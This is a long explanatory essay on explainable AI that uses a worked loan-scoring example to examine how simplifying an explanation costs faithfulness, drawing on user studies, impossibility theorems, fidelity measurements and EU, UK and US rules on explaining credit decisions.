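In the loan model, which fact to mention can depend on the comparison. Suppose the refused applicant's friend also has high debt and a short job history but has never missed a payment. The friend scores 40 and gets the loan. If the applicant asks why the lender treated them differently, "the missed payment" is a complete answer. If the friend had instead missed a payment but didn't have high debt, the complete answer would be "the debt". The lender therefore needs to know or guess which comparison the applicant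 has in mind.

Miller also describes what makes people prefer one cause to another:

- Unusual causes: people explain the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger by its faulty seals and not by the oxygen in the air, although the explosion needed both.
- Causes under someone's control: in one experiment, a man came home too late to save his wife because of a drink at a bar and three unavoidable delays. Asked which event they would undo, participants overwhelmingly chose the drink.
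- Fewer causes that explain more: participants preferred to explain a woman's weight gain, tiredness and nausea by pregnancy instead of by three separate conditions.

Following these preferences can make an explanation more satisfying but less faithful. If missed payments are rarer than high debt, people who prefer unusual causes would choose the missed payment as the explanation, while the distance formula discussed earlier would select the debt. The lender's model declines only applicants who have both, so neither is the main cause of the refusal.

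People also want causes rather than statistics. In Miller's example, a student who asks why they got 50% in an exam would not be satisfied to hear that most students got the same mark. This is awkward for a lender, because a faithful explanation of its model shows what caused a refusal but not what causes borrowers to default.

Most of this evidence concerns how people explain human behaviour and everyday events. Miller argues that people will expect the same kind of explanation from AI, because they tend to attribute human traits to it.

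### Seeing how the model works

An explanation that is easy to follow does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two features or eight. Some participants saw how much each feature added to the price, while others saw only the prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model. The visible formula was the model itself, so it was a perfectly faithful explanation.

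In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of an eight-feature model. Following the predictions more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than the participants.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, had the same result.

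The researchers suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, 1,000 people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing its formula no longer made them worse at correcting its error. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment was unusual, and the formula made only those without the warning worse at correcting the error. This suggests that a lender could help its caseworkers more by flagging unusual applications than by showing them a complete formula.

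Using fewer features may help people with some tasks but not others. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* found that two features made the model easier to predict. In its first two apartment experiments, people who saw all eight features with their weights did worst at predicting the model and at estimating prices. The researchers had not planned that comparison, but it fits their account of information overload. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), however, found no evidence that the number of features affected people's ability to recognise the more accurate model.

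### Whether explanations improve joint decisions

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines experiments from 27 articles in which people had to choose between categories. People who saw an AI system's output with an explanation did better than people without any help by 0.52 standard deviations. They did better than people who saw only the output by just 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). A typical person with an explanation therefore did better than about 54% of the people who saw only the output, where 50% would mean no benefit.

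Even this estimate may be too high. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the gain was 0.05, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. In those with the highest risk, it was 0.28. The gain was 0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences were not significant. Counterfactuals may still be useful to a refused applicant, who wants to change an outcome rather than classify a case.

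Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) used a stricter standard when they re-analysed 74 studies in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*. They tested whether people and AI together did better than the better of the two alone. When people saw explanations but never learned the correct answers, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they also learned the correct answer after each case, it did better by 0.30, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, which includes zero. No study had varied this feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap. The two analyses are compatible, because an explanation can slightly improve how people use an AI system's advice and still leave them less accurate than the system.

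Feedback is hard to provide in lending. A caseworker may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

Explanations can also improve results without helping people recognise errors. Suppose an AI system makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 75 are right, and a caseworker accepts 60% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. The caseworker accepts 45 right recommendations and rejects 10 wrong ones, so 55 decisions are correct. If explanations raise both rates to 80%, 65 decisions are correct, but the caseworker accepts 20 wrong recommendations instead of 15.

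In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) studied 240 people who judged used-car prices with advice from an AI system. The system combined two assessments, one based on the car's photographs and the other on its specifications. Some participants saw both assessments, and some saw explanations in plain language. The explanations improved accuracy, but people followed both right and wrong advice more often. Seeing that the two assessments agreed also made people more likely to follow the advice, although the researchers had set the advice to be right 75% of the time whether the assessments agreed or not. Seeing them disagree did not change people's decisions.

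*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI system's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Lage and colleagues cite a study of medical advice in which very detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the system too much. In that study, giving short explanations or none prevented the overreliance but reduced trust.

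Selecting which parts of an explanation to show may help. *From Text to Trust* (2025) cites a study in which highlighting the parts that matched people's own reasoning reduced over-reliance. But a selection based on what people already think could leave out the spurious feature that a developer or auditor most needs to see. In a study of 136 people, *Imperfections of XAI* (2025) found that incorrect explanations affected both people's reliance on AI and their performance with it.

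### Persuasion is a separate effect

Unlike a caseworker, a person who receives a decision usually can't overrule it but may be able to appeal. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation. ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, gives the average scores on seven-point scales.

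| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process is reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

These large differences fit earlier work. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that people see AI judges as less fair than human judges, but that making the AI's decisions easier to interpret narrows the gap.

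The Dublin results show that explanations can persuade people to accept a decision, but not that they help people judge whether it was right, because the reported measures cover only trust, fairness and the intention to appeal, and leave out the explanation's faithfulness. A general account of how the AI worked reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as an account of how it reached its recommendation, so much of the effect may come from receiving any explanation at all. In the researchers' analysis, feeling treated with respect also accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust, so a false explanation in the same polite tone might work just as well.

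Fewer appeals are a good thing only if the rulings that go unchallenged are correct. Suppose 100 people lose their cases and 10 of the rulings are wrong. If half the people appeal, whether or not their ruling was right, the appeal court reviews 45 correct rulings and 5 wrong ones. If explanations lower the appeal rate to 40% for correct and wrong rulings alike, it reviews 36 correct rulings and 4 wrong ones. The court hears nine fewer unnecessary appeals, but one more person is left with a wrong ruling.

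A faithful explanation should discourage appeals against correct rulings and encourage appeals against wrong ones, because it lets people see when a ruling relies on a mistake. Researchers could test this by giving some participants an explanation that includes a claim about them they know is false, and checking whether those participants are more likely to appeal. They would also need to study real cases, since people may act differently when the ruling is real. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations, found no study of how AI-assisted processes affected people with their own cases in the UK justice system.

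## Why a simpler explanation loses accuracy, and how much

An explanation short enough to use usually has to leave out part of the model. The loan model is small enough that we can calculate exactly how much accuracy is lost with each omission.

### The trade-off in the loan model

Suppose the lender wants to explain the risk score with a linear formula and can choose how many facts to include. The average score over the eight cases is 45. The variance, which is the average squared difference from 45, is

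(35² + 25² + 5² + 5² + 15² + 5² + 35² + 45²) / 8 = 675.

A formula with no facts would give everyone 45 points, with an average squared error of 675. In the linear surrogate fitted earlier, a missed payment adds 40 points, high debt 30 and short job history 10. Including a fact that is true in half the cases and adds b points reduces the error by b²/4, because the fact puts half the cases b/2 above the average and half b/2 below. The three facts therefore reduce the error by 400, 225 and 25. The remaining 25 comes from the interaction between high debt and a missed payment.

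| What the formula includes | Best formula | Average squared error | Variance explained | Decisions reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No facts | 45 | 675 | 0% | 6 of 8 |
| Missed payment | 25 + 40M | 275 | 59.3% | 6 of 8 |
| Missed payment, high debt | 10 + 30H + 40M | 50 | 92.6% | 8 of 8 |
| All three facts | 5 + 30H + 40M + 10S | 25 | 96.3% | 8 of 8 |
| All three facts and the interaction | 10 + 20H + 30M + 10S + 20HM | 0 | 100% | 8 of 8 |

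How much accuracy a simpler explanation loses depends on whether the lender is explaining the score or the decision. As terms are added to the formula, accuracy for the score rises steeply and then levels off, while accuracy for the decision stays flat and then jumps. A formula with only the missed payment would decline everyone who has missed one, including two applicants the lender accepts, so it is no more accurate than accepting everybody. Adding high debt makes all eight decisions correct. The rule "decline if the applicant has high debt and has missed a payment" is therefore a perfectly faithful explanation of the decision, but it would be a poor explanation of the score.

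The loss of accuracy also depends on what counts as one term. If the lender treats "high debt and a missed payment together" as a single term, the best one-term formula is 31.7 + 53.3HM, which explains 79.0% of the variance. A missed payment alone explains only 59.3%, but the combined term requires the reader to take in two facts.

The percentages also depend on how common each case is among the applicants. The table counts all eight cases equally. If only one applicant in ten had missed a payment, and the facts were otherwise equally common and unrelated, the missed payment would explain 48% of the variance, and the missed payment and debt together would explain 89%.

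### The shortest exact explanation

Several researchers have tried to prove that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures the complexity of a model f by K(f), the length in bits of the shortest computer program that gives the same output as f for every input. This is its Kolmogorov complexity. An explanation g is also a function from inputs to outputs, so it has a complexity K(g). Rao's Complexity Gap Theorem is that if

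K(g) < K(f) − c,

where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then g and f give different outputs for at least one input.

The proof is by contradiction. If g matched f on every input, the short program for g would also be a program for f. The shortest program for f could then be no longer than the one for g, which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler than f.

The theorem sets no minimum on how often a simpler explanation and the model differ. Suppose a lender's model uses thirty yes/no facts about each applicant and follows the two-fact rule, except that it accepts one combination of facts that the rule would reject. Specifying that combination takes about 30 bits. An explanation that leaves it out is shorter and gives the wrong decision for one combination in more than a billion, which perhaps no applicant will ever have. Rao also argues that no regulation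 can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error at once. The gap theorem alone does not establish this, because for most purposes an error that rare is negligible.

The theorem also doesn't rule out a short, exact explanation of a large model, because it compares the explanation with the shortest program that behaves like the model, which may be much shorter than the model's own file. If a network with a million weights learned the eight loan decisions perfectly, one sentence could still explain it exactly. Since no general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, a developer usually can't tell in advance whether such an explanation exists.

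Restricting an explanation to a group of similar cases can reduce the error. Rao shows that, for a given length, the worst-case error of the best local explanation is no larger than that of the best global one, because any explanation that works everywhere also works locally. For example, among applicants who have missed a payment, the loan score is exactly 40 + 40H + 10S. This formula uses only two facts and no interaction, but it doesn't apply to other applicants.

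### Performance, complexity and length

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring the model's performance into the argument. They prove that an AI system cannot combine a complex environment, good performance, an explanation people can understand and complete faithfulness. Their main inequality, for an input x and the correct output y, is

−log Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c.

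Q(y | x) is the probability the system assigns to the correct output, so the first term is small when the system performs well. The explanation e has |e| characters, each of which takes up to L bits to store. C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, and c is a constant. An explanation is "completely faithful" if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any precision.

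The proof treats the explanation as part of a compressed file. A completely faithful explanation is enough to work out the system's probabilities, and standard coding methods can then encode the correct output y in about −log Q(y | x) bits. The explanation and the code are together enough to reconstruct y, so their combined length can't be much less than that of the shortest program that does so. The term with the factor of 2 accounts for the extra bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

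Suppose the shortest program for the correct output is a million bits long, and the system gives that output a probability of 1 in 1,024, equivalent to 10 bits. Ignoring the constant, a completely faithful explanation then needs about 143,000 characters at 7 bits each, or roughly 31,000 words.

Suzuki and Wang use length as a stand-in for understandability because "understandable" has no agreed mathematical definition. A short explanation can still be hard to follow, but nobody can understand one that is too long to read, so proving that no short explanation exists also proves that no understandable one does. For example, the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, describe it completely, but reading them day and night at a normal speed would take a person about 14 years. Some long texts are easy to understand because they are repetitive, such as "01" written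 a million times, but they can be replaced by a short instruction, such as "write '01' a million times".

The inequality is weaker than the four-part conclusion suggests. One way to produce an output is to store it, so C(y | x) can't be much larger than the output, and the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than that. It requires practically nothing for a loan decision, which is a single yes or no, and at most about 300 words for a 300-word assessment. The minimum is unreadable only for long or detailed outputs, such as images. A full explanation of a language model may well have to be far longer than this minimum, but the inequality doesn't prove that.

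The result also applies only to completely faithful explanations. Suzuki and Wang leave open how long an explanation must be to be right 99% of the time. They recommend explaining the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and designing regulation on the assumption that explanations will be incomplete. An organisation could also replace the original model with the surrogate and accept worse predictions. The surrogate can then be its own exact explanation.

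### What a reader can infer from a list of scores

Attributions reduce a model to one number per feature. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what can be learned from those numbers about the model's behaviour near an input. Its theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction's difference from the baseline, the Shapley property also called efficiency. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

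Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and an applicant who earns £30,000 has a risk score of 60, while the average score is 45. The attribution must then assign all 15 points of the difference to income. It would do this whether a small pay rise would lower the applicant's risk score or raise it, so it doesn't show whether a higher or lower income would reduce the score.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any number of features. For any attribution score and any pattern of behaviour near the input, some model has both. Someone who uses only the score to decide whether the output rises with a feature can't be sure of doing better than guessing. Their guaranteed rate of correct detections is never higher than their rate of false alarms.

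The theorem has two main assumptions. The feature must be able to take many values, with some baseline cases outside the neighbourhood of interest, and the type of model must be flexible enough to bend outside that neighbourhood. Most neural networks meet the second condition. The loan model doesn't meet the first, because its features are only yes or no. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models either, because their slopes are the same everywhere. For very small changes, the plain gradient gives the right answer even when SHAP and integrated gradients fail.

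A guarantee has to hold for every model of a given type, so explanation methods might do better on trained models than the theorem suggests. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks on eight datasets, changing each feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing at showing whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the model was sensitive to it. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The remedy is to decide on the question and query the model directly. For example, the lender can find out whether a pay rise would help by running the model with several higher incomes.

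### When an explanation rules something out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, propose a weaker requirement that applies to more kinds of explanation. A person who knows the type of model and sees one output can rule out every model of that type that would have given a different output. An explanation is "informative" if it also rules out some way the model might behave on a random sample of other inputs. If it doesn't, the person can't draw any certain conclusion from it about any other case.

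| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable models in general | The slopes, and how fast they change, have known limits |
| SHAP scores | Decision trees of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor with less than 100% precision | Decision trees of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor with 100% precision | – | Always, for trees of any depth |
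| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | Decision trees of any depth, continuous models | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Counterfactual known to be the nearest | – | Always, for trees of any depth and continuous models |

Suppose an applicant who earns £30,000 learns that the lender would have accepted an income of £45,000. If the model's decisions can vary arbitrarily between nearby incomes, it might accept £45,000 and refuse £45,100. But if the lender can guarantee that £45,000 is the nearest change that works, the applicant knows that no smaller rise would be enough. Search software usually can't guarantee this. Collecting more explanations doesn't help either, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them. A flexible enough model can match each explanation within a region so small that it contains none of the sampled cases.

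These results depend on a strict standard, under which an explanation is informative only if it rules something out with certainty. For deep trees, an anchor with 95% precision is "uninformative" by this standard, even though a randomly chosen person who satisfies the rule has a 95% chance of the same outcome. Günther and colleagues leave such probable conclusions to later research, and they accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or finding faults in code. They are concerned with serious decisions, where people expect to rely on an explanation. They recommend also telling the recipient something about how simple or stable the model is.

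### Measured trade-offs

The proofs describe the best possible explanations or the least favourable models, but measurements on actual surrogates show that fidelity often levels off early, as it does for the loan score. *AtomEx* (2026) explains vision transformers with scorecards, which add up a few whole-number points. Each condition on a card compares the area covered by one group of image elements with a threshold. The table gives the fidelity of scorecards and decision trees on test images, averaged over the main tasks.

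| Number of conditions | Scorecard | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.98% | 97.61% |
| 2 | 98.12% | 98.43% |
| 3 | 98.67% | 98.52% |
| 4 | 98.75% | 98.18% |
| 5 | 98.82% | 98.22% |
| 6 | 98.95% | 98.26% |

Adding a second condition to the scorecard cuts its disagreement with the model from 4.0% to 1.9%. Adding four more reduces it only to about 1%. For most readers, the second condition is probably worth the effort, but not the sixth.

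The decision tree is most faithful with three conditions and slightly less faithful with more. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) found a larger drop on the Emotions dataset, in which each item can have several labels. Explanations made of one decision tree per label scored 0.858 with about three features and 0.764 with about 20, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

This is consistent with Rao, who shows that the best explanation of a given length can't get worse as the length limit rises, but a fitting procedure may not find the best one. A tree allowed more questions can start to match peculiarities of the cases used to fit it that don't recur in the test cases. So a team that finds its explanation inaccurate shouldn't assume that a longer one will help.

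A better method can improve both accuracy and simplicity. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) compares two ways of extracting rules from a type of neural network that classifies items in a graph, such as research papers linked by citations. On the Cora dataset, the paper's own method reached 90.7% fidelity with 77 rules, while the other reached 78.6% with 318. On PubMed, the figures were 99.9% with 31 rules and 69.7% with 153. Few people would read even 77 rules. Accuracy and simplicity conflict only once an explanation is about as accurate as its length allows, and many explanations in use may not be.

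### Adding detail until an explanation is faithful

In *Evolving Explanations*, Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026) managed the trade-off by starting with a simple explanation and adding detail only when a test showed it was needed. They worked with formulas that software had fitted to data. One language model described a formula in words, and another tried to reconstruct the formula from the description. The researchers then compared the two formulas' outputs on 200 inputs. A description passed if the largest difference was at most 2% of the standard deviation of the data's output values. If it failed, the first model wrote a new description at the next level of detail.

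They ran the procedure 250 times on five datasets.

| Level | What the description had to cover | Runs that had passed by this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The overall trend | 4.0% |
| 2 | Each term and its direction | 57.2% |
| 3 | The relative size of the effects | 70.4% |
| 4 | Curves and interactions | 79.6% |
| 5 | Every term in full mathematical detail | 84.0% |

More than half the runs passed by the second level, so always using full detail would often have produced longer descriptions than necessary. But 16% of runs failed at every level. Pass rates also varied with the fitted formula. All 50 runs passed on a dataset where the formula was one input multiplied by another, compared with 62% on the hardest dataset.

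Larger formulas tended to need more detail, but the correlation was weak (0.28). On four of the five datasets, the level of detail needed varied more between repeated attempts at the same formula than between different formulas, so much of the measured variation came from the language model's inconsistency. The researchers used only Llama 3 8B, a small model, to write and check the descriptions, and a stronger model might need less detail.

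The levels are also only instructions to the language model. A description that gave only directions would not let anyone recover the numbers this precisely, so the descriptions that passed at level 2 probably contained more than the prompt asked for. Before any second attempt, the checking model was told how large its first error had been, a hint that an ordinary reader wouldn't get. Mayrhuber and colleagues have not yet tested whether people find the descriptions useful.

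The test measures only how faithfully a description matches the formula, so an accurate description of a poor model can pass. On one artificial dataset, 90% of the runs passed even though the formulas explained only 12% to 30% of the variation in the data.

This short description of the loan model would pass: "Start with 10 points. Add 20 for high debt, 30 for a missed payment and 10 for a short job history. Add another 20 if the applicant has both high debt and a missed payment."

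### Leaving something out and saying something false

An explanation can lose accuracy by leaving out part of the truth or by stating something untrue, and the two affect the reader differently. In the loan table, high debt adds 20 points without a missed payment and 40 with one, so "High debt adds 30 points" is false for every applicant. "High debt adds between 20 and 40 points, depending on your other circumstances" is nearly as short and is true. The false version would lead the refused applicant to conclude wrongly, as the linear surrogate did, that clearing the debt is not enough. With the true version, the applicant would conclude that clearing the debt would lower the score from 90 to between 50 and 70, and would know to ask the lender for the exact figure.

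An omission can become an error if the reader takes the explanation to be complete. Mayrhuber and colleagues note that language models tend to round the numbers in a formula or drop its interaction terms. If a letter gave the loan formula without its interaction term, the applicant's points would add up to 70 instead of 90, even though each number in the letter was correct. The lender could prevent this error by adding that other combinations of facts can also affect the score.

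This distinction also limits what Rao's theorem implies. The theorem assumes that an explanation gives an output for every input, but a person can write one that leaves some cases open. "The lender declines everyone who has high debt and a missed payment" is true of the loan model and doesn't cover other applicants. A short explanation of a complex model can't be right about every input, but it can avoid errors by leaving some out, as anchors with 100% precision do.

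A linear surrogate also gives an output for every case, but it can be made to match the model on the case being explained, as anchored explanations do. This doesn't always reduce fidelity. In 56 of the 160 cases that Koriche and colleagues tested, LIME had no advantage in fidelity over the best anchored explanation.

An explanation sometimes has to leave something out to avoid being false. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of closely related features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose a lender has two equally accurate models, one that uses high debt and one that uses renting, and the people in its data who have high debt are the same people who rent. A faithful ranking would put debt first for one model and renting first for the other. A stable ranking would be the same for both models, and a complete one would put one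 feature above the other, so a ranking that was both would be wrong for one of the models. The lender can avoid this by reporting a tie, which leaves out the order but is not false for either model.

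## Choosing the balance for a particular use

An organisation should decide whether it needs an opaque model before it decides how much an explanation may leave out. In the loan example, a tree with two questions makes the same eight decisions as the opaque model, so the lender could use the tree instead, and every explanation would be exact. Real models are seldom so easy to replace, and researchers disagree about how hard an organisation should look for a simpler model.

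### Whether to use an opaque model at all

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues against assuming that an interpretable model will predict less well. As Phillips and colleagues summarise her argument, an organisation making high-stakes decisions should avoid an opaque model unless it can prove that no interpretable model is equally accurate. This rule is attractive because people read an interpretable model itself, so its explanation can't be unfaithful.

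Taken literally, the rule requires a proof that is almost never available, because there are far too many possible interpretable models to rule out. A lender could meet a weaker version by seriously trying to build an interpretable model and comparing it with the opaque one on the same applicants.

The difference in accuracy in such comparisons varies widely. In the earlier examples, one tree was 2.7 percentage points less accurate than a neural network at finding protein-coding regions, while another accounted for only about half as much of the variation in household income as an ensemble. But both trees were small, and an interpretable model may not have to lose that much accuracy. Phillips and colleagues list newer ones, such as decision lists and additive trees, that are often more accurate than basic ones. According to Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In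 Law*, banks often choose simple scoring methods anyway because their staff find them easy to work with.

The loss can also be financial. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025) considers a firm that must choose which customers to target by a rule short enough to state in a sentence. In its illustrative calculation, the rule costs $2.3 million in profit, while the expected penalty for keeping the opaque model is $2 million, so a firm that considered only money would keep the model. The result depends on simplifying assumptions, and according to the paper, the EU's AI Act has since raised the penalties.

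Defenders of post-hoc explanation point out that people already rely on experts who can't fully explain their own judgements. *Position*, a 2024 workshop paper by Oh, cites studies in which experts' attention followed a different pattern from the reasoning they reported. Oh concludes that an approximate explanation can justify a scientific insight if researchers state its limits and test it against evidence. The argument excludes explanation methods that do no better than chance. It also covers only scientific models, where a researcher, unlike someone refused a loan, can follow up an explanation with an experiment.

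In June 2026, Oh and Jin set a stricter limit. If a scientist uses a faithful explanation to form a hypothesis about the world, that hypothesis needs support from outside the model, such as established theory, a similar system whose workings are known, or an experiment. This limit matters less to a lender, which has to explain only what its model did.

Rudin has said that acceptable evidence would be proof that no interpretable model predicts as well, while Oh would accept an empirical test showing that the explanation is reliable within its stated limits. A lender can gather both kinds of evidence for its own model, and often one result will settle the choice.

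The choice is hard when the interpretable model is slightly less accurate, because measuring accuracy cannot settle whether its extra errors are worse than the opaque model's wrong explanations. Suppose a lender decides 10,000 applications a year and refuses 2,000. If the interpretable model's error rate is one percentage point higher, it makes 100 more wrong decisions. If the opaque model's explanations are unfaithful for 5% of refusals, 100 people get a wrong reason. Some of the wrong decisions are loans to people who will not repay, and the lender bears much of that loss. The wrong reasons all go to refused applicants and make it harder for them to notice a mistake.

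### Guidance on what an explanation should contain

Official guidance agrees that an explanation should suit its recipient, but not on whether it may become less faithful to do so.

The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) tells government agencies that most AI systems need post-hoc explanations that "balance accuracy and simplicity". It gives no method for finding the balance, but it lists four principles: explanations should be contrastive (why this outcome and not another), selective, suited to the audience's knowledge, and general enough to help people predict what the system will do in similar cases.

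These principles can conflict. If the refused loan applicant asks why a friend with high debt but no missed payment was approved, "the missed payment" is a contrastive and selective answer. But it generalises badly, because a reader would wrongly expect the lender to refuse everyone who has missed a payment. The guidance also suggests prompt-based explanations for language models, but the tests with planted hints show that these explanations often omit what changed the answer.

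Under the agency's technical standard, *Statement 5*, agencies "must" explain the system, including its capabilities and limitations, but only "should" explain its outputs to users and avoid confusing or misleading explanations.

Phillips and colleagues treat understandability and accuracy as two separate principles, so an explanation that everyone understands can still fail on accuracy. Separating them is more useful than trading one off against the other, because good writing can't make up for a wrong reason. But they let the measure of accuracy vary with the level of detail, since a short explanation for the public can't include everything an expert would want.

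The UK guidance by the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute covers the rationale for a decision, who is responsible for it, what data the organisation used, and what it did about fairness, safety and the system's impact. Attributions and counterfactuals help mainly with the rationale. An applicant who wants to know who can review a refusal needs a name or a department, which no analysis of the model will provide. The guidance tells organisations to choose among these types of explanation according to the setting, the impact on the person, the data, the urgency and the audience. It dates from 2020, before the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the UK's rules on automated decisions, so its account of the law needs checking against the new rules.

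The international specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) goes furthest towards simplicity. It allows an explanation for an end user to "optimize for comprehension" over faithfulness to the system's inner workings, for example by picking out the facts that the user can control. It also says an explanation can express a rationale, which identifies what affected the system's decision, or a justification, which gives enough information to reach the decision, whether or not the system used it. Suppose the refused applicant also has no savings, and the loan model ignores savings. "You have no savings" might justify a refusal to a cautious banker, but it isn't why the model refused. A lender that relied on the definition of a justification without checking its legal duties could send a letter that breaks the law.

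### What the law requires

The main EU standard comes from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court, this information suggested that CK was creditworthy, although the assessment had found the opposite.

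The Court held that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people in CK's position a right to a concise, easily understood explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, and a company can't withhold an explanation because its system is complex. The explanation must therefore be both faithful and simple, and a company can't offer more of one in place of the other.

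The Court added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual. But people must also be able to understand which of their data the company used, and a single counterfactual may not show this. For the loan applicant, "We would have accepted you without the high debt" is true but leaves out that the missed payment also counted. A lender would be safer mentioning both the debt and the missed payment.

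The GDPR right covers decisions made solely by automated means. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive is broader because it applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. Consumers can ask for a clear explanation that includes the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), these provisions apply from 20 November 2026.

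Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The EU is still phasing in the duties for high-risk systems. A list of feature scores would not explain the system's role, because it can't show whether a caseworker was free to overrule the system. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive applies instead for credit scoring. Article 86 would still matter for other high-risk uses, such as recruitment.

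US credit law requires less explanation but is more specific about reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender can't leave out a principal reason to keep the list short. But it can write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short, so an accurate notice may not tell the applicant what to change.

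Under the commentary, a lender can choose reasons from a scoring system by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with either the average for all applicants or the average for those who only just passed. The two comparisons can give different reasons. The table shows both for the loan applicant, with the interaction points split evenly between debt and the missed payment. A higher score is worse in the loan model, so the factor with the largest positive difference is the main reason.

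| Compared with | High debt | Missed payment | Short job history |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight cases | 17.5 | 22.5 | 5 |
| The accepted case closest to the cut-off | 30 | 10 | 0 |

The missed payment comes first in one comparison and high debt in the other, but both methods put these two facts at the top, so a notice that names both is safe. A notice that gave only the first reason would change with the method. It would also leave out the other fact, even though the lender would have accepted the applicant without it.

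These duties also remain in force after the regulation's revision, which took effect on 21 July 2026. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the US consumer law organisation NCLC, lists three major changes, none of which concerns the statement of reasons.

Colorado will go further from 1 January 2027, when its law will require explanations of consequential decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies the law as SB 26-189. According to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026), banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct errors. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). A complete list of data could run to several pages, so the main reasons need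 to come first.

### Whether technical explanations meet these standards

Górski doubts that they do. A lender might tell an applicant that being 55 contributed 40% towards a rejection. Even if that attribution is faithful, it doesn't tell the applicant whether the lender was entitled to consider age at all. Górski calls such explanations a "regulatory fiction", because the lender formally complies without telling the applicant anything useful. Górski proposes interpreting the right to explanation as including a legal justification. For example, the Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess people using relevant, accurate and proportionate information about their finances, so a lender would have to explain why a missed payment meets that test.

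This is a legal argument supported by Górski's experience of building explainable systems, not an experiment on what consumers understand. The argument is right that no attribution can show that a decision was lawful. But a justification can't replace a faithful explanation. A lender could persuasively defend refusing people with no savings even if its model had never considered savings. The applicant needs to know the actual reason first, and then why the lender is allowed to use it.

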